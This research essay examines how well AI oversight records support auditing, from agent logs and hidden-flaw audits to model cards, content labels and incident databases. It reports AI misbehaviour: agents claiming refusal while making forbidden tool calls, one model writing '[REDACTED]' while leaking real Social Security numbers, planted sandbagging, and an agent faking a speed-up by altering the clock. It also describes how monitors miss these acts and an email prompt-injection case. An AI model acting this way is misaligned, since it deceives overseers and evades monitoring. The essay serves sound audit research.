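For the first three models, a refusal is a useful sign, but GLM-4.7 attempted forbidden calls so often that even after a refusal, the chance of one was still more than half. For GPT-5.2, refusals appeared in about 33% of the runs with a forbidden call and about 45% of the runs without one, so an auditor can learn very little from them. A company therefore can't assume that a refusal means the same thing in the logs of different models.

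The instructions also affected the results. When they stressed safety, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Even then, the six models produced 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call.

Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound. The researchers scored only the final message, after the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data and then decided not to pass it on. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls, and some of the refusals may only have been reports of the block. An auditor who read only the final message would still have been wrong to conclude that the model never tried.

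GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real values, such as Social Security numbers, into its tool calls. A log of only the messages would make it look as though the model had protected the data.

The legitimate requests provided a check on the labels. The rules wrongly classed a call as forbidden in 3.8% of the 3,887 runs with legitimate requests. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. In one of the misclassified runs, DeepSeek checked the single setting it was asked to check, then also requested the entire configuration, which a strict auditor might also class as forbidden.

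Much of the difference between the models came from how often they used tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of the runs with forbidden requests, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. In runs with at least one tool call, every model attempted something forbidden at least 76% of the time. A log field showing whether the agent used any tool would be a simple baseline, and an auditor should check whether refusals add information beyond it. A full log of the tool calls would be better than either. The models are several releases old, so the rates for current ones may differ.

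### Audits of models with a hidden flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a whole model and ask auditors to find it. For the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic trained a model with the secret goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models are AI systems that score another model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three identified the goal. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

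Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 95%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other flaws. The study included no clean model, so it could not measure false alarms. Expanding it would have taken a lot of work. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimates that building the flawed model took the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, although a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months. Human auditors also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

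In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the flaw. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended every audit with ten guesses about the flaw. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

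The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which generated many pieces of text for the model to continue. Tools that gave the agent access to the model's internal workings did less well overall than the best tools that used only text.

AuditBench had no clean models either, and its scoring doesn't penalize false accusations, so an audit can contain nine of them and still succeed. Someone who knew the 14 possible flaws could name any ten without looking at the model and succeed 71% of the time. The agent had to think of its own guesses, so its success rate is still meaningful, but we can't infer from it what the agent would have said about a model with no flaws.

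The study also shows that more records can make an auditor worse. One tool gave the agent summaries of the 50 conversations with the model that other software had picked as the most concerning or bizarre. With these summaries, the agent's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It caught models deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but agents mistook this for flattery.

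The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in its study of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a practice round and a final round, each with two sandbagging models and three clean ones. In each round, one team of three or four people tried to tell them apart. The practice round allowed 40 hours of work in total. The final round allowed 160 hours without training the models, then another 80 hours in which the team could train them.

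| Round | Sandbagging models identified | Clean models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first part of the final round, and two in the second. Calling every model clean would have been right three times. If the researchers had left out the clean models, the team would have appeared to do equally well every time.

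One of the clean models was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team didn't know this. It expected the apparently larger model to be more capable, and put the chance that the model was sandbagging at 95%. The team also described Cedar, one of the real sandbaggers, as "the only model that should be deployed".

Cedar's transcripts gave no obvious sign of sandbagging, because the researchers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's answers. The team's probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, gave Cedar higher scores across many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as one clean model's overuse of double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

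Once training was allowed, the team trained Cedar on a single correct answer from each of several tests. Its performance rose sharply, and the team correctly identified it as sandbagging. Such a rise isn't conclusive evidence of sandbagging, though, because the same training raised one clean model's score on a difficult science test by 10 percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate detection rates. The Wilson interval for one success in two trials is 9% to 91%. Their results are better evidence of how audits go wrong, especially when clean models behave oddly.

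### Collections of labelled transcripts

Auditing a few models takes weeks, but software can review thousands of transcripts in a day. Testing such software requires transcripts with trustworthy labels. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built a collection of these called MALT (METR, 2025). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. METR focused mainly on sandbagging and reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended.

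METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed models to sabotage tasks, give up early or refuse on false grounds. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they had been told to do this, which would have revealed that the cases were planted, so METR had an AI model edit out these remarks. It ran the ordinary transcripts through the same editing process so that signs of editing would not distinguish the planted cases.

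The collection includes 1,014 transcripts that people reviewed and judged harmless, and another 8,229 that METR presumes are harmless. METR estimates that 6% of the second group, or about 490 transcripts, are mislabeled. That is several times the number of natural reward hacks, so treating the whole group as harmless could badly distort a test. METR reports its results for the reviewed transcripts only.

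At a 5% false-alarm rate, METR's best AI monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff could handle roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. Hiding the agents' reasoning from the monitors made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

In one of the surprising misses, an agent asked to make a program run faster altered the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. It described this "performance trick" in a code comment. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported no tampering with the timing. The transcript contained all the information needed to catch the agent, so the monitor was at fault.

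*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, gives figures for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR found reward hacking in only 18 of 789 runs. Its monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the other runs, which makes 15 real alarms and about 35 false ones. On *EvilGenie*'s own tasks, GPT-5 as a judge also missed 16.7% of hacks but had a false-alarm rate of only 1%. All the hacks it missed were ambiguous cases.

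The newest and broadest comparison is *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026). It brought together eleven public datasets and tested six AI models as monitors on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The best monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUC of 0.962 and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The worst, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35% of the clean transcripts.

A company that relied on the best monitors' overall scores would probably expect too much of them. Among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, than on the other four. Only those two contain long runs by agents using tools, so they most resemble the logs a company would want to monitor. Quan and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in task, length and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause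 of the gap.

Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always help. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, the AUC of a small monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.78 to 0.85, while Qwen Flash's fell from 0.98 to 0.95. The reasoning apparently contained useful evidence that the smaller model couldn't use. Finding the exact place where an agent cheated is harder, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aligning Autoresearch* that current AI research agents can't do it well enough.

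### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Marks favours planted faults because they let researchers count what an auditor misses, but still sees a "huge risk" of developing methods that work only on them. METR says that its own prompted examples are often obvious. In one, the agent wrote that it wanted to appear to be a weaker model and so would make some reasoning errors. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model narrowly to have one fault may leave traces that a natural fault would not. The objection also applies to AI companies' tests of their own monitors. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that results from artificial attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

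Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, so the models didn't need to reason about when or how to do it. A model that did need to might reveal its plan in its reasoning. The test also included clean models with odd habits meant to cause false alarms, and most ordinary models would probably be less confusing.

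How researchers plant a flaw strongly affects whether an audit finds it. In AuditBench, some models learned their flaw from documents describing it and others from examples of the behaviour, and the researchers used two methods to train them not to confess. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% with the hardest. Success also varied by flaw. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but in one group of models it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. An average across such different cases depends heavily on which flaws the researchers included.

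Few studies compare planted and natural faults directly, and in Xu and Gao's comparison the type of task also differed. METR's monitors did better on reward hacking, where the examples were mostly natural, than on sandbagging, where they were mostly planted. This doesn't show that planted faults are harder to detect, because sandbagging may be harder to detect than reward hacking whether or not it is planted.

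Collections of natural cases are prone to verification bias. METR looked for reward hacking by checking unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and using AI models to classify transcripts. A hack was less likely to enter the collection if its score looked normal and its transcript contained none of those words. A monitor's detection rate on natural cases may therefore be too high, for the same reason as its rate on planted cases.

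A good reply to the objection is that a reader that misses obvious faults will probably miss subtle ones too. The monitor that overlooked the altered clock is a convincing example. Some conclusions also don't depend on how typical the planted cases are. For example, *Mind the GAP* disproves the claim that a refusal guarantees the agent took no forbidden action, and this holds however rare such requests are in practice.

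The reply works less well for records than for readers, because a planted case may lack the traces that a natural one would leave. Suppose staff mostly misdirect emails when they hurry and skip the approval step, so a missing approval helps identify these emails. If the company's testers plant misdirected emails but complete every approval, the approval field will look the same for planted and correct emails, and the company might wrongly discard it. An auditor should check that the planted cases went through the same process as real ones before concluding that a field is uninformative.

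The auditor can also plant faults in several ways and report the results for each separately. Marks suggests testing auditors on flaws that people discovered only after a model's release, such as reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 3.7 or the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These flaws arose naturally, and wide use has shown that they are real. But they are now well known, so an AI auditor might name them from memory without finding evidence in the model. And if it reported a further problem that no user had noticed, the researchers would have to work out whether the problem was real.

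## What studies of model cards and metadata tags show

Model cards and content tags are among the few oversight records that outsiders can easily collect, so researchers have studied thousands of them. Most of these studies report which records exist and what they cover. Some audits also check whether tags are accurate, but hardly any research tests whether models with reassuring documentation are safer than other models.

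### Empty risk sections

Many AI developers share their models on the website Hugging Face, often with a model card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined the cards on the site in July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, then checked what those sections contained.

| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
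|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 14% |
| With substantive risk information | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| After removing duplicates | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 54,448 had no substantive risk information. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the default template unchanged, so the section contained only a request for details. Most of the others referred the reader to another card. Many of the remaining 9,668 cards had the same text as another card, so the researchers kept only the most downloaded card with each text, which left 2,672.

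The same group's *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of cards omit risks. This treats any card with a risk section as discussing risk, even if the developer never filled it in. If we count only substantive information, about 98% of cards omit risks. *RiskRAG* also describes 96% of risk sections as copies, but most of these are the empty template. Among the sections with real content, about 72% were duplicates.

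The decline is also steeper when empty sections are excluded. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell only from 17% to 14%, but the share with substantive information in that section fell from at least 13% to 2%. This share fell even though the number of informative cards roughly doubled, because the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

Cards for popular models probably include risk information more often than these figures suggest. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 32,000 cards that found risk sections in 17% of all cards but in 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

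To build their catalog, Rao and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o read the 2,672 cards and list each risk as a short phrase. Its lists agreed with human annotators' lists for 90% of a sample of 50 cards (Wilson interval 79% to 96%). Software then merged phrases with similar wording and meaning, leaving 3,588, and the researchers cut these to 2,863 by hand. Some phrases are specific, such as one about trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the short chunks of text a model processes). Others, such as "makes mistakes", are true of every model, so they can't help anyone choose between models.

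### What identical text rules out

Alglave and Cousot's argument implies that nobody can use the risk sections to tell apart models whose cards share the same text, however detailed that text is. These models include the 52,983 with the empty template.

But a copied warning can still be informative. For example, 1,000 models adapted from one base model might all carry its warning about medical errors, and 50 of them might later cause harm. Another 1,000 models adapted from a different base model might carry a different warning, and 10 of them might cause harm. A reader who knows these rates can't use the warning to identify the 50 harmful models in the first group, but can tell that a model from that group is five times as likely to cause harm as one from the second. A copied warning may also be accurate, because adapted models often inherit the faults of their base model.

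Even an empty section might help predict whether a model causes harm. Developers who ignore the template may also skip safety testing, in which case models with empty sections would cause more harm than average. Or they may mostly be hobbyists sharing experiments that nobody uses, in which case these models would cause less. We can't tell which without data on what the models did.

The same is true of the 2,672 cards with distinct text. An original warning can be wrong, and a developer might list many risks because the model is dangerous or because the developer is careful. Measuring duplication therefore shows how many models can't be told apart by their text, but not whether models with different texts cause harm at different rates.

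### Warnings compared with recorded harms

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks in model cards with harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. The database contained 869 incidents in January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the risks and incidents into seven categories, and its labels matched human labels 84% of the time in a sample of 50 risks.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
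|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Fraud and other malicious uses account for over a fifth of the incidents but few of the warnings. Developers may overlook these uses because they depend on what users do. But the comparison counts all 37,401 mentions of risk, including copies, so one widely copied warning can strongly affect the result. The incident figures also depend on which failures journalists cover.

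Even a perfect match between the two columns wouldn't show that model cards predict harm. Suppose half of all cards warned about bias and half about fraud, and incidents were split the same way. Every bias incident could still involve a model whose card warned only about fraud. Many of the incidents also involve systems that never had a Hugging Face card, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

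There doesn't seem to be any published study that links the content of individual model cards to later incidents with the same models. Such a study would be hard to do, because a news report may name a product without saying which model it used, and popular models will be involved in more incidents simply because more people use them.

A benchmark would provide an easier ground truth. Researchers could take 200 language models of similar size and popularity, half with a warning about bias in their cards, and give them the same bias test. If the two halves did equally well, the warning would probably not predict the kind of bias the test measures. The researchers would need to use each card as it stood before anyone published test results for that model.

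### Disclosure by the largest developers

The leading AI companies publish longer documents, often called system cards, which may include the results of safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 items. The average score was 41. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

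Twelve of the companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluation. Eight companies described the safety measures they had added to their models, but only three reported how well those measures worked.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company can get full marks for disclosing bad results. For example, IBM reported safety scores, where higher is better, of 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, but it would have earned the same point for reporting 0.2. IBM's figures are also labelled as results for Granite 3.0, although the model under assessment was Granite 3.3. For some items, a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier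 that does.

The scores also depend on who gathered the information. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six. Those six scored about half as much on average. Companies that submitted reports could include facts they had never published. They may also be more open in general, so who compiled the reports may not explain the whole difference.

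Similar problems make it hard to interpret the fall in the average score from 58 in 2024. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and nine were unchanged, and the set of companies was different. Some of the decline seems to be real, though. Seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower in 2025, and some had stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

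To find out whether more transparent companies have safer models, researchers would need an independent measure of each company's safety. With 13 companies, the rank correlation between transparency and safety would have to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Incident counts would be a poor measure of safety because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. They might appear in fewer news stories than a company with a popular chatbot even if their models were no safer.

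### Documentation for agents

There is less public information about agents than about the models they run on. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The missing share was 66% for business agents, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat agents.

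The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. A model that is harmless in conversation might delete files once it has access to them.

The index uses "none found" when the researchers found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something was absent. A company may run many safety tests and publish none of them, so the 135 gaps are evidence of missing public records, not necessarily of missing safeguards. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

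The researchers did not test the agents themselves, so the index can't show whether better-documented agents are safer. It lists eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, including Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, and Manus, which had information in only one. This doesn't show that disclosure is unrelated to safety, because security researchers probably spend more time on famous agents, and a company that discloses more about its tests may also disclose more about its failures.

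The index also lists HubSpot's Breeze agents as having undergone penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but HubSpot publishes neither the methods nor the results. This disclosure is uninformative because the entry would be the same whether the experts had found nothing or dozens of serious flaws.

### Labels on AI-generated images and videos

Labels on AI-generated content are easier to test than model cards, because an auditor can generate an image and know that it should be labelled. Many labels rely on Content Credentials, metadata that can show which camera took a picture, which software edited it or which AI system made it. An article in the AI Incident Database calls this metadata "tamperproof", but notes that the system is voluntary and useless if social media platforms ignore it.

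In an October 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest correctly labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but none of the others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

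In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows the results. The last column is calculated assuming that 30% of the images on a platform are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a real photograph as AI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated |
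|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 12% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 12% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 18% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 22% |
| Instagram | 14% | 27% |

Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 items, so the absence of a label there lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated only slightly, from 30% to 27%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Results varied widely with the tool that made the content, which the averages don't show. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so everything they missed must have come from Google's or Meta's tools. An auditor who had used only OpenAI's tools would have reported a detection rate of 100% for these three platforms. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also made a difference, and that Meta didn't seem to add Content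 Credentials to what people made on its meta.ai website.

Both audits used only AI-generated content, so they couldn't measure how often platforms label real photographs as AI-generated. In 2024, Meta put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs that photographers had only retouched, and changed the wording to "AI info" after they complained. If a platform mislabelled 5% of real photographs, labels would be about 13 times as common on AI images as on real ones at LinkedIn's detection rate, but only about three times as common at Instagram's. An auditor could measure the rate of false labels by posting a few hundred photographs straight from a camera, and others with light edits, alongside the AI images.

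Another approach is to sample ordinary posts, both real and AI-generated. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) collected 10,722 recent posts by running the same keyword searches on four platforms. It compared the platforms' labels with manual judgements of whether each post in a sample of 500 was AI-generated or manipulated. A study like this can count false labels as well as misses, and its cases are more typical of what users see. Its ground truth is weaker, because an AI image that fooled both the platform and the annotators would count as a real photograph correctly left unlabelled. The paper describes such annotation as inherently uncertain.

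Platforms also rely on the people who post content to label it. In December 2026, Hutchinson reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling. This may help with people who are willing to disclose AI use but whose software adds no metadata. It will probably help less with people who want to deceive, since they have a reason to leave the label off. Its effect on them depends largely on how well Instagram can detect AI content without relying on the creator.

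A platform can also label most AI content and still miss the harmful content. Suppose 90 of 100 AI images are harmless pictures made with mainstream tools that add metadata, and the other 10 are faked news photographs made with tools that don't. A platform that labelled 80 of the harmless images and none of the fakes would still have a detection rate of 80% for AI content. Its labels might even make the fakes more convincing if users came to assume that unlabelled images were real.

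### Licence tags on datasets and models

A licence tag describes what people may legally do with a dataset or model, such as whether they may use it commercially. An auditor can check the tag against the licence that the original author chose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues, 2023) checked more than 1,800 text datasets used to train AI models in this way. On popular hosting websites, more than 70% of licences were missing and the error rate was above 50%. The websites often listed a dataset under a more permissive licence than its author had intended.

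A wrong licence tag can do more damage than a missing one, because a company that sees "commercial use allowed" has little reason to check, whereas a missing tag may lead it to look up the original licence or avoid the dataset. The direction of the error also matters, since a tag that is too permissive could lead to a lawsuit, while one that is too strict keeps the company from using a useful dataset.

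Tags on models can be wrong in the same way. If a developer adapts a model licensed only for research and uploads the result with a tag allowing commercial use, the new tag may be invalid. An auditor can discover this by tracing which model the new one was adapted from, but not by looking at the tag alone.

Even an accurate licence tag would be a poor guide to safety, because a dataset can be validly licensed for commercial use and still contain private medical details or instructions for making a weapon.

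### The test that trust seals failed

A study of websites shows how AI documentation might be properly tested. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified them as trustworthy. In a 2009 paper, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had a seal with sites that didn't. To judge which sites were actually trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, checked their downloads for spyware, and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

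Edelman's sample contained more than half a million sites. Among those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The seal was about 2.2 times as common among untrustworthy sites as among trustworthy ones. It therefore distinguished between the two groups in the wrong direction, and a careful user should have treated it as a warning, though only a mild one because most sites with the seal were trustworthy.

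Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which happens when an offer mainly attracts the people that the organisation making it least wants. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, and if the certifier does little checking, the dubious site can get one without changing its behaviour. Seals from BBBOnline, a stricter certifier, didn't have this problem, and sites with them were slightly more trustworthy than average.

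Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse. The repeat was meant to address the objection that the first comparison was unfair because simple websites, which don't collect email addresses or offer downloads, have few ways to misbehave and little reason to want a seal. TRUSTe mainly certified privacy policies, so a site could meet its requirements and still distribute unwanted software, but a visitor who saw the seal would probably have taken it as a more general sign of trustworthiness.

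Researchers could run a similar test on AI products by attacking agents with and without a given certificate in the same way, for example by hiding malicious instructions in web pages, and comparing how often the attacks succeed. Staufer and colleagues found a documented compliance standard, usually for information security, for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. The five without one would be too few for a reliable comparison, so researchers would need to include less popular products.

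The result for system cards may differ from the result for the seals. Adverse selection requires a record that is valuable to bad companies and cheap for them to get. A detailed system card is expensive to produce, and companies with alarming test results may prefer not to publish one, which would make publication a good sign. But Wan and colleagues suggest that a company that reports risks could face more lawsuits. Some companies with safe models might stay silent for that reason, which would make silence harder to interpret.

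### Why documentation can be useful anyway

Someone choosing a model often needs to know whether it suits a particular job, not whether it is more dangerous than other models. A warning that a model can't handle long texts is useful to a company that wants to summarise contracts, even if models with such warnings cause no more harm on average than models without them. The company could also use a list of the languages in the training data to rule out models that would work badly for its customers.

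Some experimental evidence suggests that better documents change how people choose models. The RiskRAG software uses existing model cards and 649 past incidents to draft a risk report for a model, which lists possible uses, risks and ways to reduce those risks. Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to make the case for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for this task. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for work in the media industry. With the RiskRAG reports, they gave better arguments for their choices and were more cautious.

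These studies measured preferences and reasoning, so they don't show that people chose safer models. To test that, the researchers could have offered pairs in which one model had a known flaw and counted how often people chose the other. If software automatically drafts every risk section, a completed section will no longer be evidence that the developer thought about the risks.

Documentation also gives outsiders something to check. Nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index publish a list of the risks they considered, and Wan and colleagues note that other researchers can design tests to match these lists. Published claims can also matter in legal disputes. If a developer's card advises against using a model as a substitute for a lawyer, the developer can cite that warning when a customer ignores it and loses a case. If the card falsely claims that the developer tested the model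 on legal questions, the customer has written evidence against the developer.

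## What studies of incident reports show

Incident reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so nobody can use them alone to compare unsafe systems with safe ones. Readers can still use the fields in the reports to distinguish between incidents. A regulator deciding what to investigate needs to know whether an incident was severe or minor, whether the AI system caused it or was merely present, and what went wrong inside the system.

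Suppose the email company reports two incidents. In one, its agent sent a newsletter to a stranger because a customer had mistyped their own address. In the other, the agent confused two accounts and sent a patient's test results to the patient's employer. Both reports could accurately read "email sent to unintended recipient", but then the regulator couldn't tell which incident matters or which was the agent's fault.

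### Two databases with six fields in common

Most research on AI incidents uses public databases, which rely heavily on news stories. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two of them as of May 2024. The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, held 905. Only six fields were compatible: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC had fields for country and sector, and only the AI Incident Database had one for who was harmed. A researcher could therefore combine the databases to count incidents per company, but not to count the incidents that harmed patients in each country.

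The same researchers' companion study, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), found that neither database had fields for severity, cause or the version of the AI system. It counted five shared fields instead of six because it treated AIAAIC as having no incident summary.

This gap has since narrowed. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor records severity, and that an MIT project adds severity labels to entries from the AI Incident Database. That database also has optional classifications that cover some causes.

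Some entries may not be AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene give three examples from AIAAIC: smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and a copyright lawsuit over the training of AI models. They chose these examples, so we can't infer how common such entries are. All three are controversies, which AIAAIC also sets out to record.

People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether these entries are mistakes, because that depends on the definition of an AI incident. Agarwal and Nene doubt that the lawsuit meets the OECD's definition. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote a version that covers breaches of intellectual property law and environmental harm, including harm that developing an AI system indirectly leads to. The lawsuit could qualify under that wording, and perhaps even the smog.

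A few people's judgement also strongly influences what the AI Incident Database contains. In Agarwal and Nene's data, four named contributors had submitted about half of its incidents.

### How far readers agree

Someone has to read each report and choose its labels, and another reader might choose differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

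κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. Two people independently labelled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 labels for each. Their kappa, pooled across the labels, was 0.76, which researchers usually call substantial agreement, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 records (27%).

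Agreement between the two readers, corrected for chance, varied widely between labels. It was 0.91 for interventions by courts and police, which are usually plain from a news story, and 0.60 for denial and defensiveness, which take more interpretation. The lowest figure was 0.17, for "conflict of interest protections". Both readers applied that label to one record, one reader alone applied it to two others, and the other reader alone applied it to seven. They therefore agreed on 291 of the 300 records, or 97%. Because they used the label so rarely, they would have agreed on 96.4% by chance, and (0.970 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964) is about 0.17. Since either reader used the label on only ten records, a few different decisions would have changed this figure a lot.

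Low agreement between readers limits how well a label can distinguish between cases. Suppose half of all incidents are severe, and two readers each judge severity correctly with probability a, with independent errors. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and chance agreement is ½, so kappa is (2a − 1)². The table shows what two values of kappa would imply under these assumptions.

| Kappa | Each reader is right | Likelihood ratio of the label "severe" |
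|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 94% of the time | 15 |
| 0.17 | 71% of the time | 2.4 |

These figures are optimistic if the readers make the same mistakes, as they might after reading the same misleading article, so high agreement does not prove that a label is right. Low agreement is more damaging, although combining several readers' judgements can recover some of the lost information.

The labels in this study describe responses to incidents, so agreement about severity or cause could be higher or lower. The readers saw only lists of actions that an AI model had extracted from news articles, so they couldn't notice anything the model had left out. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two researchers who sorted manufacturers' safety notices by type of problem, a task closer to identifying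 causes.

### Evidence the public never sees

Even readers who agree completely about a news story can't learn from it the facts it omits. Ezell and colleagues argue that finding the cause of an agent's failure may require its activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it used. Public databases contain none of these, partly because companies have good reasons to withhold logs that may include users' messages and documentation that may include trade secrets.

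Their main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have misclassified the instructions as a request from its user, or it may have classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public record is the same in both cases, so by Alglave and Cousot's argument no reader can use it to tell which occurred. The difference matters to engineers because better labelling of outside text might solve one problem but not the other. The model's reasoning trace could help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such traces don't always reflect the reasoning behind an action.

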